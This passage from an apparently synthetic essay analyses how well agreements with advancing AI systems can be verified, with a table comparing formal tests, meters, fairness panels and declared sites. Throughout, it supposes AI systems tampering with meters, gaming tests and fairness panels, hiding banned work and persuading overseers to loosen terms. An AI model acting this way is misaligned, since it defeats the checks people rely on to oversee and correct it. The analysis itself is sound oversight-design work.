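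The number of states is a misleading measure of real computers, though. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a phone could easily record a sequence of 100 coin tosses and predict it when it repeats. An exponential advantage in states may be only a modest advantage in memory. If the weaker player could toss a new coin in every round, which the automata in this model can't do, no opponent of any size could beat it on average. The verifier in an interactive proof protects itself in the same way. But unlike a player of odds and evens, an AI system might change the rules by persuading the city to revise its agreement.

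### A frozen gap and a widening one

If AI systems stopped improving, people could spend decades studying one fixed level of ability. They could find the tricks that work on their meters and block them one by one. They could measure how often a panel accepts unfair replies and set the penalty accordingly. These measurements might still become outdated, because a system of fixed ability can keep learning about the people who judge it.

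If the gap keeps widening, last year's measurements are weak evidence about next year's system. This would least affect terms that depend on statistical soundness, but terms that depend on human judgement or physical security would need new tests for each generation, and people might learn of a weakness only after a system had exploited it.

| Type of term | If the gap stays the same | If the gap keeps widening |
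|---|---|---|
| Deliver something that passes a formal test | Lasts while people can trust their checker | Lasts on the same condition, but the system may get better at passing the test without serving its purpose |
| A program never breaks a stated rule | Lasts, because the prover supplies the proof | Lasts, if the description of the machine stays accurate |
| Readings stay within limits | Can last once people have secured the meters | Lasts only while people can secure the meters against new methods of tampering |
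| A panel finds most replies fair | Can last if people keep measuring the panel's errors | Unreliable, because the system may learn to write unfair replies that the panel accepts |
| Nothing banned leaves a declared site | Can last for violations that need many chips or large buildings | Weakens as smaller hidden sites become able to do more |
| Never do this anywhere | Doubtful from the start | Fails sooner, as hiding gets easier |
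| Act in our interest | No test to preserve | No test to preserve |

These prospects assume the city can still impose a penalty. Even if AI systems never improved again, companies and governments could keep giving them more work for decades. The city might rely on the same water system for so long that nobody remembered how to run the spare plant.
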